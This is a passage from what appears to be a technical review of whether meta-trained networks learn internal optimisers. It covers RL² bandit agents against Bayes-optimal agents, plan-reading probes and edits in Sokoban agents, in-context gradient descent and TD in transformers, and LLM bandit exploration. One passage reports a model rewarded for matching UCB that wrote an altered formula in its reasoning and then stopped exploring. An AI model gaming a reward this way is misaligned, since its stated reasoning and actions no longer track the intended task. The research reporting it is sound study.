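1. They ran both agents on the same inputs and recorded their states. In the bandits, the trained network chose the arms, and the ideal agent received the same choices and rewards.
2. They compressed the network's state to a few numbers, as many as the ideal state has, by keeping the directions in which it varied most. After training, these captured between 88% and 97% of the variation.
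3. They trained a small separate network, the map, on 500 trials to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new trials, they measured the state error, which is the average squared difference between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. Because they had rescaled the states, a map that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1.
5. They placed the translated state in the other agent and compared its output with the original agent's. The difference is the output error.

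They did this in both directions. The table shows the medians for the four bandits before and after training.

| Bandit | Reward lost against the ideal agent | State error, network to ideal | Output error, network to ideal | State error, ideal to network | Output error, ideal to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 or 0, arms alike on average | 0.109 → 0.005 | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
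| Rewards of 1 or 0, one arm usually better | 0.151 → 0.004 | 0.028 → 0.040 | 0.150 → 0.004 | 0.051 → 0.095 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
| Normal rewards, arms often far apart | 0.415 → 0.010 | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |
| Normal rewards, arms usually close | 0.083 → 0.002 | 0.119 → 0.099 | 0.085 → 0.003 | 0.181 → 0.059 | 0.060 → 0.068 |

Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the ideal agents simulate the trained networks very well, but the reverse does not always hold. They suspect that the networks store more information than they need, which the training objective allows. For instance, the networks may store the order of the tosses as well as the counts.

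### Untrained networks contain the counts too

The state errors for the bandits were low even before training, and in one of the four tasks they rose during training. Mikulik and colleagues attribute the low initial errors to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different memory state for each history, so it stores the whole history by accident, and a flexible map can learn to extract the counts.

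A memory of a single number can show the same effect. Suppose that after each pull the network halves the number and adds the reward. After three pulls, a success on the first contributes 0.25, on the second 0.5 and on the third 1. The eight possible histories give eight different values, from 0 to 1.75, so a map with eight entries can recover the number of successes without error, although nobody designed or trained this memory to count. The value doesn't always rise with the count, since 0.75 means two successes and 1 means only one. A straight line fitted to these points would capture about 78% of the variation in the counts, so requiring a simpler map makes the test stricter.

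One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) raised this worry about the map in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. The reviewer could not tell whether the match came from the agents or from the expressive network that translated between their memory and the ideal learner's, and suggested a comparison with agents that see only the last few steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained such agents, and those with short windows scored much worse. But they report only the agents' scores, which confirm that the tasks require memory and do not resolve the doubt about the map.

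A low output error should be more convincing, because the translated state must then produce the same behaviour. In the bandits, however, this error provides little information beyond the comparison of rewards. Before training, the output error was 0.114 in the first bandit and 0.419 in the third, almost the same as the reward the network lost relative to the ideal agent (0.109 and 0.415). This is probably because the ideal agent played almost perfectly even when the map supplied its counts from an untrained network's memory. The output error was high because the untrained network played badly, and it fell because the network learned to play well.

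The prediction tasks provide better evidence that training changed the memory itself. The state error from network to ideal fell in all ten tasks, and by at least two-thirds in nine. For the coin described above, it fell from 0.343 to 0.031.

### Writing an ideal memory into the network

A map from a network's memory to counts can recover information that the network never uses. A map in the opposite direction avoids this problem, because the experimenter translates the ideal learner's state into a memory state, writes it into the network, and observes how the network behaves. If the network acts on counts, it should then play well.

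In the bandit tasks, training mostly did not reduce the error. In three of the four, the trained network with an implanted state lost about as much reward as an untrained network (0.104, 0.430 and 0.068, compared with 0.109, 0.415 and 0.083). In the fourth, the error was equally small before and after training. Training helped more in the prediction tasks. For the same coin, it reduced the output error in this direction from 0.152 to 0.030.

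The networks may still use the counts despite the poor result in the bandits. The map supplies only the few main directions of the hidden state, and Mikulik and colleagues set everything else to its average. A network's choices might depend on the 4% to 10% of the variation that this removes. If the network also has several memory states for the same counts, the map will tend to give a point between them, where the network may never have been in training. Either way, the trained bandit agents behave much like the ideal agent, but the evidence that their memory matches is much weaker.

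### A control agent that is told the task

Alver and Precup (2021) took a different approach to the same question in *What is going on inside recurrent meta reinforcement learning agents?* They proposed that an RL² agent's hidden state acts as a belief state about which task it faces. If so, an agent that can identify the task in some other way should not need lasting memory.

They therefore trained a control agent, RL¹, whose memory they wiped after every episode. From the second episode onwards, they told it which task it was in. They compared it with RL² in two environments, each with only two tasks. One is a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, with ten pulls per trial. The other is a corridor with a goal at the left or right end, and the agent has two episodes to reach it.

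The two agents learned at similar rates and ended up behaving alike. In the bandit, both picked an arm at random and then stayed with the good one, for an average total of 9.5. In the corridor, both searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average. Alver and Precup conclude that the information RL² carries from one episode to the next is a belief about which task it faces.

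The experiment shows that the task's identity is all a good agent needs to carry over, though this was certain in advance for the bandit. The first pull is a guess worth 0.5 and each of the other nine is worth at most 1, so an agent that doesn't know the correct arm beforehand can earn at most 9.5. An agent that reaches this total must have a memory that distinguishes the two tasks after one pull. Alver and Precup did not examine the hidden states, so the result doesn't show how the memory represents the task or what else it contains.

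They also use their view to explain failures others had reported. One RL² agent had learned to steer a simulated ant robot forwards and could not make it walk backwards. On their account, its memory could not represent a task that never occurred in training. They similarly explain the planner-like choices in Wang and colleagues' two-step task by arguing that an agent needs a model of the task to update its belief. Bayes' rule does use such a model, but a trained network can apply the rule's results without representing the model separately, as in the four-case rule for the two-step task.

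### Where agents fall short of the ideal

The belief-state view has since become common. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RL²'s memory as closely aligned with a Bayesian belief about the task. *Meta-learned models of cognition* bases a research programme in psychology on the finding that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learners. The evidence for that finding came from very simple tasks, and there are exceptions on harder ones.

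*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to six kinds of task. It made the test stricter by letting the ideal agent choose the actions in the recorded trials. It also compared RL² with a second type of agent. In both types, a recurrent layer feeds a narrow "bottleneck" layer of 4 to 16 numbers, and the agent chooses its actions based on those numbers. RL² trains the whole network on reward alone. In the second type, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy learns to act on the bottleneck's output.

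One of the tasks is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and finding the treasure gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, which indicates the tiger's position with 80% or 70% reliability. At 80%, a single report is not enough to act on, since opening the apparently safe door would give an average reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. After two matching reports, the probability that this door is safe rises to 94%, and the average reward becomes +3.5. The belief state is just this probability. In a harder version, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step, so reports become less informative with age.

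Both types of agent came close to the ideal return on most tasks, but RL² fell short on the moving tiger with 70% reliability and on a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit. There, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the hint consistently. Kuo and colleagues note that Wang's agents received the hint in an easier form, as a list with a separate entry for each arm, whereas theirs had to interpret a single reward such as 0.3. Pulling the informative arm raises the return even if the agent uses the hint only some of the time, so the agent can learn to pull that arm before it has fully learned to use the hint.

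The table gives the average error when mapping the ideal learner's states to the network's states. High values mean the ideal belief does not determine the network's state, for example because the network stores irrelevant details.

| Task | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck | RL², recurrent layer | Predictive agent, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
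| Moving tiger, 70% reliability | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Eleven-arm bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

In the two-armed bandit and the cart task, RL² earned close to the ideal return although its states differed more from the ideal belief, so good behaviour doesn't require an ideal memory. The predictive agent's bottleneck holds a compact belief, but its recurrent layer, which carries information from step to step, also contains much that the belief does not. In the two-armed bandit, this layer is even further from the ideal than RL²'s.

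Kuo and colleagues argue that the better representation also helps on new tasks. They took agents trained on the moving tiger with 70% reliability and tested them at 80%. The predictive agent scored −15.94 on average and RL² scored −25.56. But RL² had already fallen short on the training task, so the test does not isolate its ability to generalise. Doing well on the test also takes little skill. With their discount factor of 0.95, an agent that only ever listened would score −15.7 in a 30-step trial and −17.4 in a 40-step trial, the range of lengths used in training. The predictive agent did no better than this, and RL² did considerably worse.

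Transformers trained only to predict sequences have passed a stricter test of representation. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examined networks trained on data from a process with hidden states. An ideal predictor's beliefs about this process form a fractal pattern when plotted. The same pattern appeared in the networks' residual stream, the list of numbers that successive layers read and add to. A linear projection was enough to reveal it, and such a projection is much less able than a more flexible map to create the structure itself. The result supports the view that prediction produces belief states, but it has no direct bearing on exploration because these networks choose no actions.

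### Bookkeeping or optimisation

Even a perfect match in both directions would not show whether an agent searches. A planner that works through the possible pulls and results needs to remember only the counts, as does a player that looks up Gittins indices in a table, like the ideal agent of Mikulik and colleagues. The simulation test compares states and outputs but not the computation that connects them, so both players would get nearly the same score. Yet only the planner is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

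Keeping the counts is bookkeeping by that definition, because adding 1 to a tally does not compare alternatives. Another NeurIPS reviewer similarly suggested that meta-learning in general is probably "just learning a better prior" rather than learning how to learn. The reviewer also pointed out that chess and Go programs look ahead because no simple function maps a position to the best move, and argued that these networks could not look ahead as built.

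It is very plausible that the network does not perform a full look-ahead. At the start of a 20-pull trial with rewards of 1 or 0, a planner would have to evaluate 8,855 combinations of counts, even after merging all histories with the same counts. It would also have to work backwards through 20 stages in sequence, while the network has only three layers to compute each choice. A learned formula or something like a table is a much better guess, although the network could still compare a few options one or two steps ahead.

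The choice of tasks limits the test in another way. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer doubted that problems with known solutions resemble problems of real significance. The difference matters a great deal for the question of search, because a network has little need to search in a task whose solution researchers can calculate and store in a table. Mikulik and colleagues note that their method could compare any two agents, including agents in tasks with no known solution. In those tasks, researchers could find out whether two networks work alike, but they would have no ideal agent whose workings they already understood.

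The extra information in the networks' memories is also unexplained. It might be the order of past rewards, as Mikulik and colleagues suspect, or it might include partial results of a plan that the network continues to work on at the next step. Either would raise the state error from ideal to network in the same way. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to identify the extra information, change it while keeping the counts fixed, and see whether the agent's next choices change.

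## Looking inside networks for planning and learning algorithms

In some experiments, researchers locate a piece of information in a network's memory, change it and watch what the network does next. The most detailed of these experiments used networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game that is hard to win without planning. Other researchers have looked for learning rules in small transformers, where they can sometimes read the algorithm directly from the weights.

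### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of eight by eight squares. The agent gets 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Nobody knows a short formula for Sokoban like the threshold in the safe-arm bandit.

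Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on up to 900,000 such levels. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the agent neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a recurrent network whose memory is laid out like the board. In each layer, every square has its own list of numbers, and the same small set of weights updates each square's list based on its neighbours. The version later studies examined has three layers and makes three passes through them, called "ticks", before each move.

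After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of the levels in a test set. A standard image-processing network solved 96%, and three networks with a built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. The agent's performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes, which was more than it had trained on. When Guez and colleagues made the agent stand idle for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the board-like memory did not gain from the extra time.

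Guez and colleagues defined planning by such behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser would exclude such a network unless it searches internally. Benefiting from extra thinking time doesn't show that a network searches, because an agent that gradually improves a single rough plan would benefit too.

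### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans in a DRC agent's memory. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce. For each square of the board, one probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. A second predicts whether the agent will step onto the square and, if so, from which side.

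The previous section's worry about flexible maps applies much less here. Each probe has 160 weights and receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. Several routes grow at once from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the predictions became more accurate over those ticks.

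To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They edited the memory so that the squares on the short route read "never", and they set one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions instead of the ones the probes had learned.

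| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent had to work out most of the long route by itself, so the edits did more than override single moves. This is good evidence that the stored plan guides the agent's actions. However, the levels were handmade and simple, and the success rate of the random edits varied widely.

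Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on hard levels from the standard set. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the memory to change a box's direction, the agent followed the edit in 49.3% of cases. It often did not follow edits that would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

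Taufeeque and colleagues' results also show why prediction alone is weak evidence. The probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3 on a scale where 100 means no errors, compared with 86.4 for the box probe. But edits based on the movement probe changed the agent's movements as intended in only 7.1% of cases. When the researchers forced a poor box plan on the network and then stopped, in most cases it formed a better plan and followed it.

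### What extra thinking time buys

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent solved some levels only when given the extra time. Without it, the agent put the first box on a target about four steps too early, before its plan was complete, which could block the remaining boxes.

The agent also gains time without anyone forcing it to wait. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. These might have been mere mistakes, but several results suggest otherwise:

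- On hard levels, the box probe's score was about 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 elsewhere.
- Six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
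- When they trained new agents that could stand idle at a lower cost than moving, the agents partly replaced walking in circles with standing still.

Model-free training can therefore produce an agent that delays irreversible moves while its plan improves. But the network could improve its plan without comparing alternatives, for instance by repairing one route at a time.

### Does the network compare alternatives?

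Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them. Their evidence is weakest for evaluation. In some levels, the agent first plans an obvious but blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one, or it changes which box will go to which target. They call these examples suggestive.

In 2024, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not perform search, which they defined as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. The thinking time that a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They noted that the network might still be searching with a different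 heuristic.

A year later, the same group found a much more detailed answer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. Of these, 59 are "path channels", which represent the planned routes. In one of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

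Because each channel has a readable meaning, the researchers could examine the weights between channels and work out how a plan develops:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and mark the squares next to them as possible beginnings or ends of a route.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
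3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route. These can also spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes appeared in the memory at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards then solved a 40 × 40 level. Successful predictions like these support their account of the mechanism much more strongly than a good probe score could.

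This revises the 2024 result. The network does hold rival routes at the same time and choose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and that the path-channel activations resemble a learned value function.

Whether this meets the 2019 definition depends on what counts as scoring an option. The step penalty makes longer routes worth less, but the activations do not measure a route's length. A shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first. Suppose a box can reach a target in 6 or 10 pushes, and each route grows by one push per tick from both ends. The short route is complete after three ticks and the long one after five. By then the short route may already have suppressed the long one, without the network having compared their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make an agent take the longer of two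 routes.

Computer scientists call some procedures of this kind search. Breadth-first search, for example, explores all routes at the same pace and accepts the first to reach the goal, so it finds the shortest one without scoring any. The DRC agent also generates several candidate routes, discards those that hit obstacles and keeps one that connects to a target. It fits the definition of a mesa-optimiser much better than a bandit agent that updates two estimates. But it chooses locally, between directions on each square, so it still fits poorly with the stricter definition that the group used in 2024, which requires the agent to select the plan with the highest predicted value.

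The network's design probably helped, because a memory shaped like the board, with repeated updates between neighbouring squares, is well suited to growing routes. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a network with as many layers and ticks but no board-like memory solved only 74% of test levels. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The DRC therefore resembles the intermediate case from the earlier debate, in which designers choose an architecture that encourages planning without forcing it.

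### Gradient descent in the forward pass

The Sokoban studies are about how an agent plans in a puzzle it can see. Meta-trained agents must also learn about a task they cannot fully see, so the rule a network uses to update its estimates while its weights are frozen matters as much as any planning. The clearest examples of such rules come from transformers trained to make predictions.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each item s is a list of numbers, and a fixed matrix, different for each sequence, turns one item into the next. The network does not receive the matrix and has to infer it from the items so far. A natural method is to start with a guess Φ₀ and adjust it to reduce the squared prediction error on all the pairs of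 consecutive items seen so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖².

One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ)sᵢᵀ.

In the sequence of single numbers 2, 1, 0.5, each number is half the one before. The sequence contains two pairs, 2 → 1 and 1 → 0.5. With Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the new guess is 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25, halfway to the correct factor of 0.5. The prediction for the next number is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A second step would raise the guess to 0.375 and the prediction to 0.1875, closer to the correct 0.25.

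A transformer can make the same prediction without explicitly computing the guess. In attention, its central operation, the network compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up stored values, weighted by how well the items match. The current item is 0.5, and the earlier items 2 and 1 match it with strengths 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Their stored values are the numbers that followed them, 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and multiplying it by the step size gives 0.125 again. This works exactly for linear attention, a simplified form that uses the strengths as they are. Standard attention first passes them through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1.

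### Weights built by hand and weights found by training

Von Oswald and colleagues first chose weights by hand and proved that a layer of linear attention with these weights carries out one step of gradient descent. The proof shows only that a transformer can run the algorithm. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces such weights, and the answer is clearest for the smallest networks.

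After training, a network with a single layer of linear attention had almost exactly the structure of the hand-built one, and its error matched that of one gradient step. Gradient descent reproduced the network's outputs perfectly when the step size and the initial guess Φ₀ were allowed to vary. Training had thus found a good starting point, as the outer loop does in MAML, and also a rule for improving it, which in MAML is written by hand.

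The evidence becomes less direct as the networks grow. In a network with six linear layers, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula, but they found the formula hard to interpret as an optimisation algorithm. They relied instead on the network's error, which was almost the same as that of six steps of a hand-built algorithm, and on probes, which could read the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improves the prediction. The evidence for standard transformers with softmax is similarly indirect. Similar error curves are weak evidence for a particular algorithm, because any two good methods will have similar errors on the same task.

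A mistake the networks make supports their account better. To use consecutive items as training examples, a transformer must first combine each item with its predecessor, and the first layer of the trained networks learned to do this. The researchers then gave the networks a new kind of problem, a list of questions and answers in which each answer depends only on its own question. The networks improved as they saw more examples, but did worse than they could have because they also paired each answer with the unrelated question after it, which adds nine false pairs to a list of ten examples. An algorithm that works on consecutive pairs should make this mistake.

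Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser. Each step reduces an identifiable objective, the prediction error on the items so far. But like the running average of a bandit arm, the procedure improves a prediction and does not choose actions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) likewise say that even if such a transformer optimises, this is not agentic behaviour.

### Learning values from rewards

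Temporal-difference (TD) learning is closer to what a reinforcement learning agent needs. It estimates the value of a state, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it under a given policy. The method does not wait for all those rewards. It compares the current estimate with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Let φ(S) be a list of numbers describing state S, and let w·φ(S) be its estimated value. After the agent moves from S to S′ and receives reward R, the rule is

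w ← w + α[R + γw·φ(S′) − w·φ(S)]φ(S),

where α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. The expression in square brackets is the TD error, the difference between the new estimate and the old one.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer with linear attention can carry out this rule. (This is not the Wang whose group ran the bandit experiments.) They chose the weights by hand so that each layer applies one update, averaged over all the steps in the context.

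An example with a short corridor shows what the layers do. The agent moves from A to B for no reward, then from B to the exit for a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, all value estimates start at 0, and the step size is large enough for each update to correct the whole error.

| Layers completed | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

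The first layer gives B a high value estimate, and the second uses that to raise the estimate for A. In a corridor with five such places, it would take five layers for the reward to affect the estimate for the first place. The depth of this network therefore limits how far back a reward can affect the value estimates.

Training can find these weights too. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks and scored it only on its value estimates. The layers shared 162 trainable weights, only nine of which need to be non-zero in the hand-built solution. On average over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched this solution, up to a scaling factor. The same network could have run residual gradient, a competing method for which the researchers also found weights by hand, but training led to TD. They built two further methods by hand, and it is not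 known whether training would ever find any of these three alternatives.

TD appeared in the network only when both the connections between states and the descriptions φ varied across tasks. This fits the argument about RL², that a network does not need to adapt to what never changes. The theory of why training finds TD is less complete. For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that once the weights have a certain structure, further training on average preserves it, but they did not prove that training will reach this structure.

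This network fits the 2019 definition of an optimiser even less clearly than von Oswald's does. TD is not gradient descent on the squared error, because it treats the estimate for the next state as fixed even though that estimate depends on the same w. The network still runs a recognisable learning algorithm in its forward pass, so a network can learn a learning rule without explicitly representing an objective that the rule minimises.

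### The gap between these networks and RL²

None of these networks combines the features that make meta-trained agents interesting. The Sokoban agents were not meta-trained across episodes. Each episode is a new puzzle, and the agent sees the entire board from the start, so it doesn't need to experiment to learn about the puzzle. Its memory helps it plan within an episode, but Sokoban training, unlike RL² training, does not reward it for gathering information to use in later episodes.

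The transformers infer something hidden, but they do not choose what to observe. Those studied by von Oswald and colleagues predict artificial sequences, while those studied by Wang, Blaser and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy they are given, and so never have to give up reward for information. Much of the exact analysis also depends on linear attention, although Wang, Blaser and colleagues report similar results with softmax attention.

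A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that clearly dissects the learning algorithm of an agent trained as in RL². Kuo and colleagues did train RL² agents, but they compared what the agents' memory represents with ideal beliefs, which does not show how the network turns that memory into a choice. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines how a transformer learns new tasks from rewards in its context, including tasks that require planning. However, the transformer's outer loop is supervised, whereas RL² learns from reward alone. This matters because training a network to imitate correct actions can produce a Thompson sampler.

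The Sokoban results make it more plausible that reinforcement learning could produce an RL² agent that searches, and the transformer results make it more plausible that such an agent could contain a recognisable learning rule. They provide little evidence about how likely either is in a bandit, where counts and a learned formula are enough. A better test would be a variant of Sokoban in which some boxes are too heavy to push and the agent has several episodes to discover which. A good agent would need to remember which boxes are heavy and plan new routes around them. Researchers could then edit its memory of a single box and see whether its planned routes change before it moves.

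## Language-model agents trained or observed to explore

Language-model agents keep much of their memory as ordinary text, whereas researchers have to decode a list of numbers to find out what an RL² agent remembers. Before each choice, the model reads a context that records its past actions and rewards and often includes some of its own written reasoning. Unlike RL² agents, language-model agents have also learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, including descriptions of how to explore, before anyone trains them on bandits or games.

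### Bandits in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 would explore when given a description of a bandit problem in the prompt and no further training. In the main version, the best of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other four did so with probability 0.4, and most trials lasted 100 pulls. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by adding a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, replacing the list of past pulls with a summary, or telling the model to reason in writing before it answered.

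In five of ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm during the second half. The greedy algorithm failed this way in 48% of runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%. With some other prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way and kept pulling all the arms about equally often.

The only combination that worked gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a summary of the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, and a repeated instruction to reason in writing. In 40 longer runs of 200 pulls, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm by the halfway point in 3% of cases, compared with 12% when it was given a raw list of past pulls instead of the summary. With the summary, an ordinary program kept the belief state that an RL² agent has to learn to keep itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that such a summary may be hard to design for more complex tasks.

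GPT-4's rewards over 100 pulls did not reveal how little it explored. On a scale where 0 means always pulling a bad arm and 1 means always pulling the best one, its median score with the basic prompt was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for Thompson sampling. It often settled on an arm early, and in some runs that arm happened to be the best one. When the researchers extended the trial to 500 pulls, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in more than 60% of runs and earned much less than the standard algorithms.

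Tests in 2025 found similar failures. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models that received only a broad goal often committed early to poor arms, and an explicit instruction to explore helped considerably. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models of three sizes 50 pulls on ten-armed bandits. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, tried only 6.5 of the ten arms on average, and without written reasoning the models tried about a quarter of the arms. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, regardless of the reward.

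When Schmied and colleagues forced the 27-billion-parameter model to try every arm once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. The model could therefore use information about the arms but did not collect enough of it on its own. By contrast, some RL² agents stopped exploring because they could not yet use what they found early in training. A language model that already uses results well should benefit from exploring earlier in training, so training on rewards may be easier to get started.

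### Training on bandits and the pull of greed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on the rewards from many bandits. This lowered the models' regret, the shortfall in reward compared with always pulling the best arm, and raised the smallest model's coverage of the arms by 12%. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried arm during training raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Because the bonus directly rewards exploration, this result doesn't show that a model would learn to explore for the sake of later rewards.

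Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained three versions of a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls, then tested them on 64 new bandits with 300 pulls each. At each pull, the model received a summary of the results so far and reasoned in writing. The first version learned from the bandit's own rewards, and the second learned to imitate worked UCB calculations. The third was rewarded whenever it picked the same arm as UCB, regardless of its reasoning.

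| Agent | Average reward | Best arm pulled | Arm with highest average pulled | Trials without the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
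| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

On average, the trained models did about as well as the standard algorithms, and the gains carried over to trials six times as long as those in training. But the trained models stopped choosing the best arm more often than the untrained model did. The highest failure rate was six of 64 trials (9.4%). UCB failed in three and the untrained model in none, so the difference from UCB could easily be due to chance.

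Chen and colleagues attribute the greedy tendency to UCB, which explores early in a trial but later mostly picks the arm with the highest average, as its uncertainty bonuses shrink. A model can therefore earn most of the reward for matching UCB by picking that arm. Some of this greedy behaviour may also be correct, because an agent with only 50 pulls should explore less than one with 300. Even a Bayes-optimal agent will sometimes abandon the best arm for good if that arm's early results are poor and few pulls remain.

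The model that earned rewards for matching UCB also changed the formula in its written reasoning. UCB's bonus for an arm is C√(log t / N), where t is the total number of pulls, N is the number of pulls of that arm, and C is a constant, 0.5 in this experiment. In 98% of its answers, the model wrote N + 1 in place of t. Suppose an arm has an average of 0.2 after two pulls, while the best of the other arms keeps a score (average plus bonus) of 0.8. Under UCB, the neglected arm's bonus grows as the agent pulls other arms and exceeds 0.6 from the 18th pull, so the agent tries the arm again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so the agent never pulls the arm again.

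### Rewarding success on a later attempt

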